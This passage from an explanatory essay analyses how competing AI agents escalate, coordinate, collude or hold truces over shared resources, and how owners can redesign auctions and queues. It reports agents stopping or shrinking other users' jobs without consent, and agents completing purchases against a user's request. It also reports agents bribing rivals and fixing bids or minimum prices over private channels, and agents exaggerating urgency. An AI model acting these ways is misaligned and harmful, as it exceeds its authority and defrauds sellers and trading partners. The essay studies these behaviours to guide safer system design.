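The result when agents know which period is the last supports the worry about taking turns. Even Claude Sonnet, which never attacked in the first two versions, attacked in every game when told the number of periods. An owner who wants agents to keep a truce would do well not to tell them which contest will be their last.

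An operator can also try to reduce escalation through an agent's instructions. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had eight copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model, play nations in a 14-day crisis. They scored each action from −2 for peace moves to 60 for nuclear escalation. Asking the model to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut the average score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. A similar request to weigh its objectives against the risks cut it by 28%, and a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%.

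Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their aims. This matters in a contest because a bidder that always concedes avoids escalation but never wins. If one operator tells its agent to give way and the others don't, the others' agents get the resource. Calming instructions are therefore more useful to an owner who can give them to every agent than to a single operator.

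They also found that making the model's choice of words less random reduced the average score by up to 48%. In a war of attrition, the same change could be harmful, because it would make copies of a model more likely to pick the same limit.

Both studies simulate war, where an attack can end the conflict at once. Neither includes a price that rises step by step or bidders that lose what they have paid. The studies make it plausible that messages and instructions would restrain bidding agents, but they don't estimate by how much.

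### One agent for everyone

If separate agents struggle to agree, their users could share a single agent. *Worse Together* compared a single coordinator with teams in which each user had their own agent. In its largest test of shared computing, between 4 and 16 researchers needed more of a language model's output than their joint budget allowed. The table shows the value of the completed work as a share of the highest value possible.

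| Model | One coordinator | Separate agents with messages | Separate agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

The results suggest that the teams suffered mostly because nobody decided which jobs mattered, not because agents fought. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, but runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

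The results of adding a leader with no jobs of its own support this reading. Every version of the leader improved the Claude teams' performance, and in groups of 4 and 8, teams whose leaders were told to rank jobs by value did better than the single coordinator. Users could therefore keep their own agents and still get most of the benefit of central control.

In a related test, agents working for four programmers shared the machines that check new code before a release. With Opus 5, separate agents delivered 81% of the possible value and a coordinator delivered 92%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 93%. Both teams reached 97% when they had a leader, a published order of priority and an instruction to drop the last item. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the published order alone, which settled in advance what they would otherwise have had to negotiate.

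Direct messages did not always help. When agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without direct messages and 69.5% with them, though both kinds of team could read shared notes. In group orders and bookings, agents often completed the purchase before a relevant message reached them. The researchers reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the user's request in 73% of reruns, compared with 46% without the rule. A deal between bidders could fail in the same way if an agent can raise its bid before reading the offer.

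### When a truce harms somebody else

An agreement between bidders can defraud the seller. If two bidders take turns winning a prize worth 100 points for 5, the seller collects 5 each time instead of the nearly 100 that an all-pay auction might have raised. The GPT-3.5 agents that offered bribes not to bid, or proposed a maximum bid, were trying to avoid an expensive contest, but from the auctioneer's perspective they were rigging the auction.

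Whether the owner should object to the truce depends on what happens to the bids. If they consist of wasted computing time, the truce saves 95 points that would otherwise be lost. If they are payments to the owner, the truce only moves 95 points from the owner to the bidders. Even where the credits are worthless outside the auction, as in SCARCE, low agreed bids may hide which agent has the most urgent job.

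Cooperation between competing agents can also hurt the people they trade with. Anthropic's selling agents used a private channel to agree on minimum prices, and the Gemini agents that Yao and colleagues tested cut their bids far below equilibrium when the prompt recommended it. Fixing prices takes much the same abilities as ending a fight: making an offer, recognising restraint and returning it. An owner who encourages truces should therefore keep a record of the agents' messages, and a seller who depends on the revenue should set a minimum price. If the minimum is 60, bidders who take turns winning still pay 60 each time.

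### Removing the contest

The owner can often avoid these problems by changing the rules so that the loser pays nothing. If two agents value a turn at 100 and 50 credits, the owner can hold a second-price auction, in which both do best to bid their true values. The first gets the turn for 50 and the second pays nothing, so neither has a loss to try to win back. If the owner can use the 50 credits, the auction yields the full value of 100, compared with an average of 87.5 in a sealed all-pay auction.

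This works only if agents compete by bidding. Agents that can delete each other's files or ignore a lock can still fight after the auction, so the owner also has to restrict what they can do to one another's work.

A queue needs no bids, but first come, first served favors whoever asks most often or fastest, which encourages the kind of flood of requests seen in Anthropic's job-queue test. Giving each operator one ticket and drawing the order at random removes the reason to repeat a request, but an urgent job may have to wait behind a trivial one.

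A scheduler can put urgent jobs first if it knows which jobs are urgent. Agents have a reason to exaggerate, so someone with no stake in the result should set the priorities, as the release manager does in *Worse Together*. The same study warns that such an authority may not exist where agents from different users happen to meet. Without one, nobody can impose a queue or a price, and the agents would have to arrange a truce themselves.
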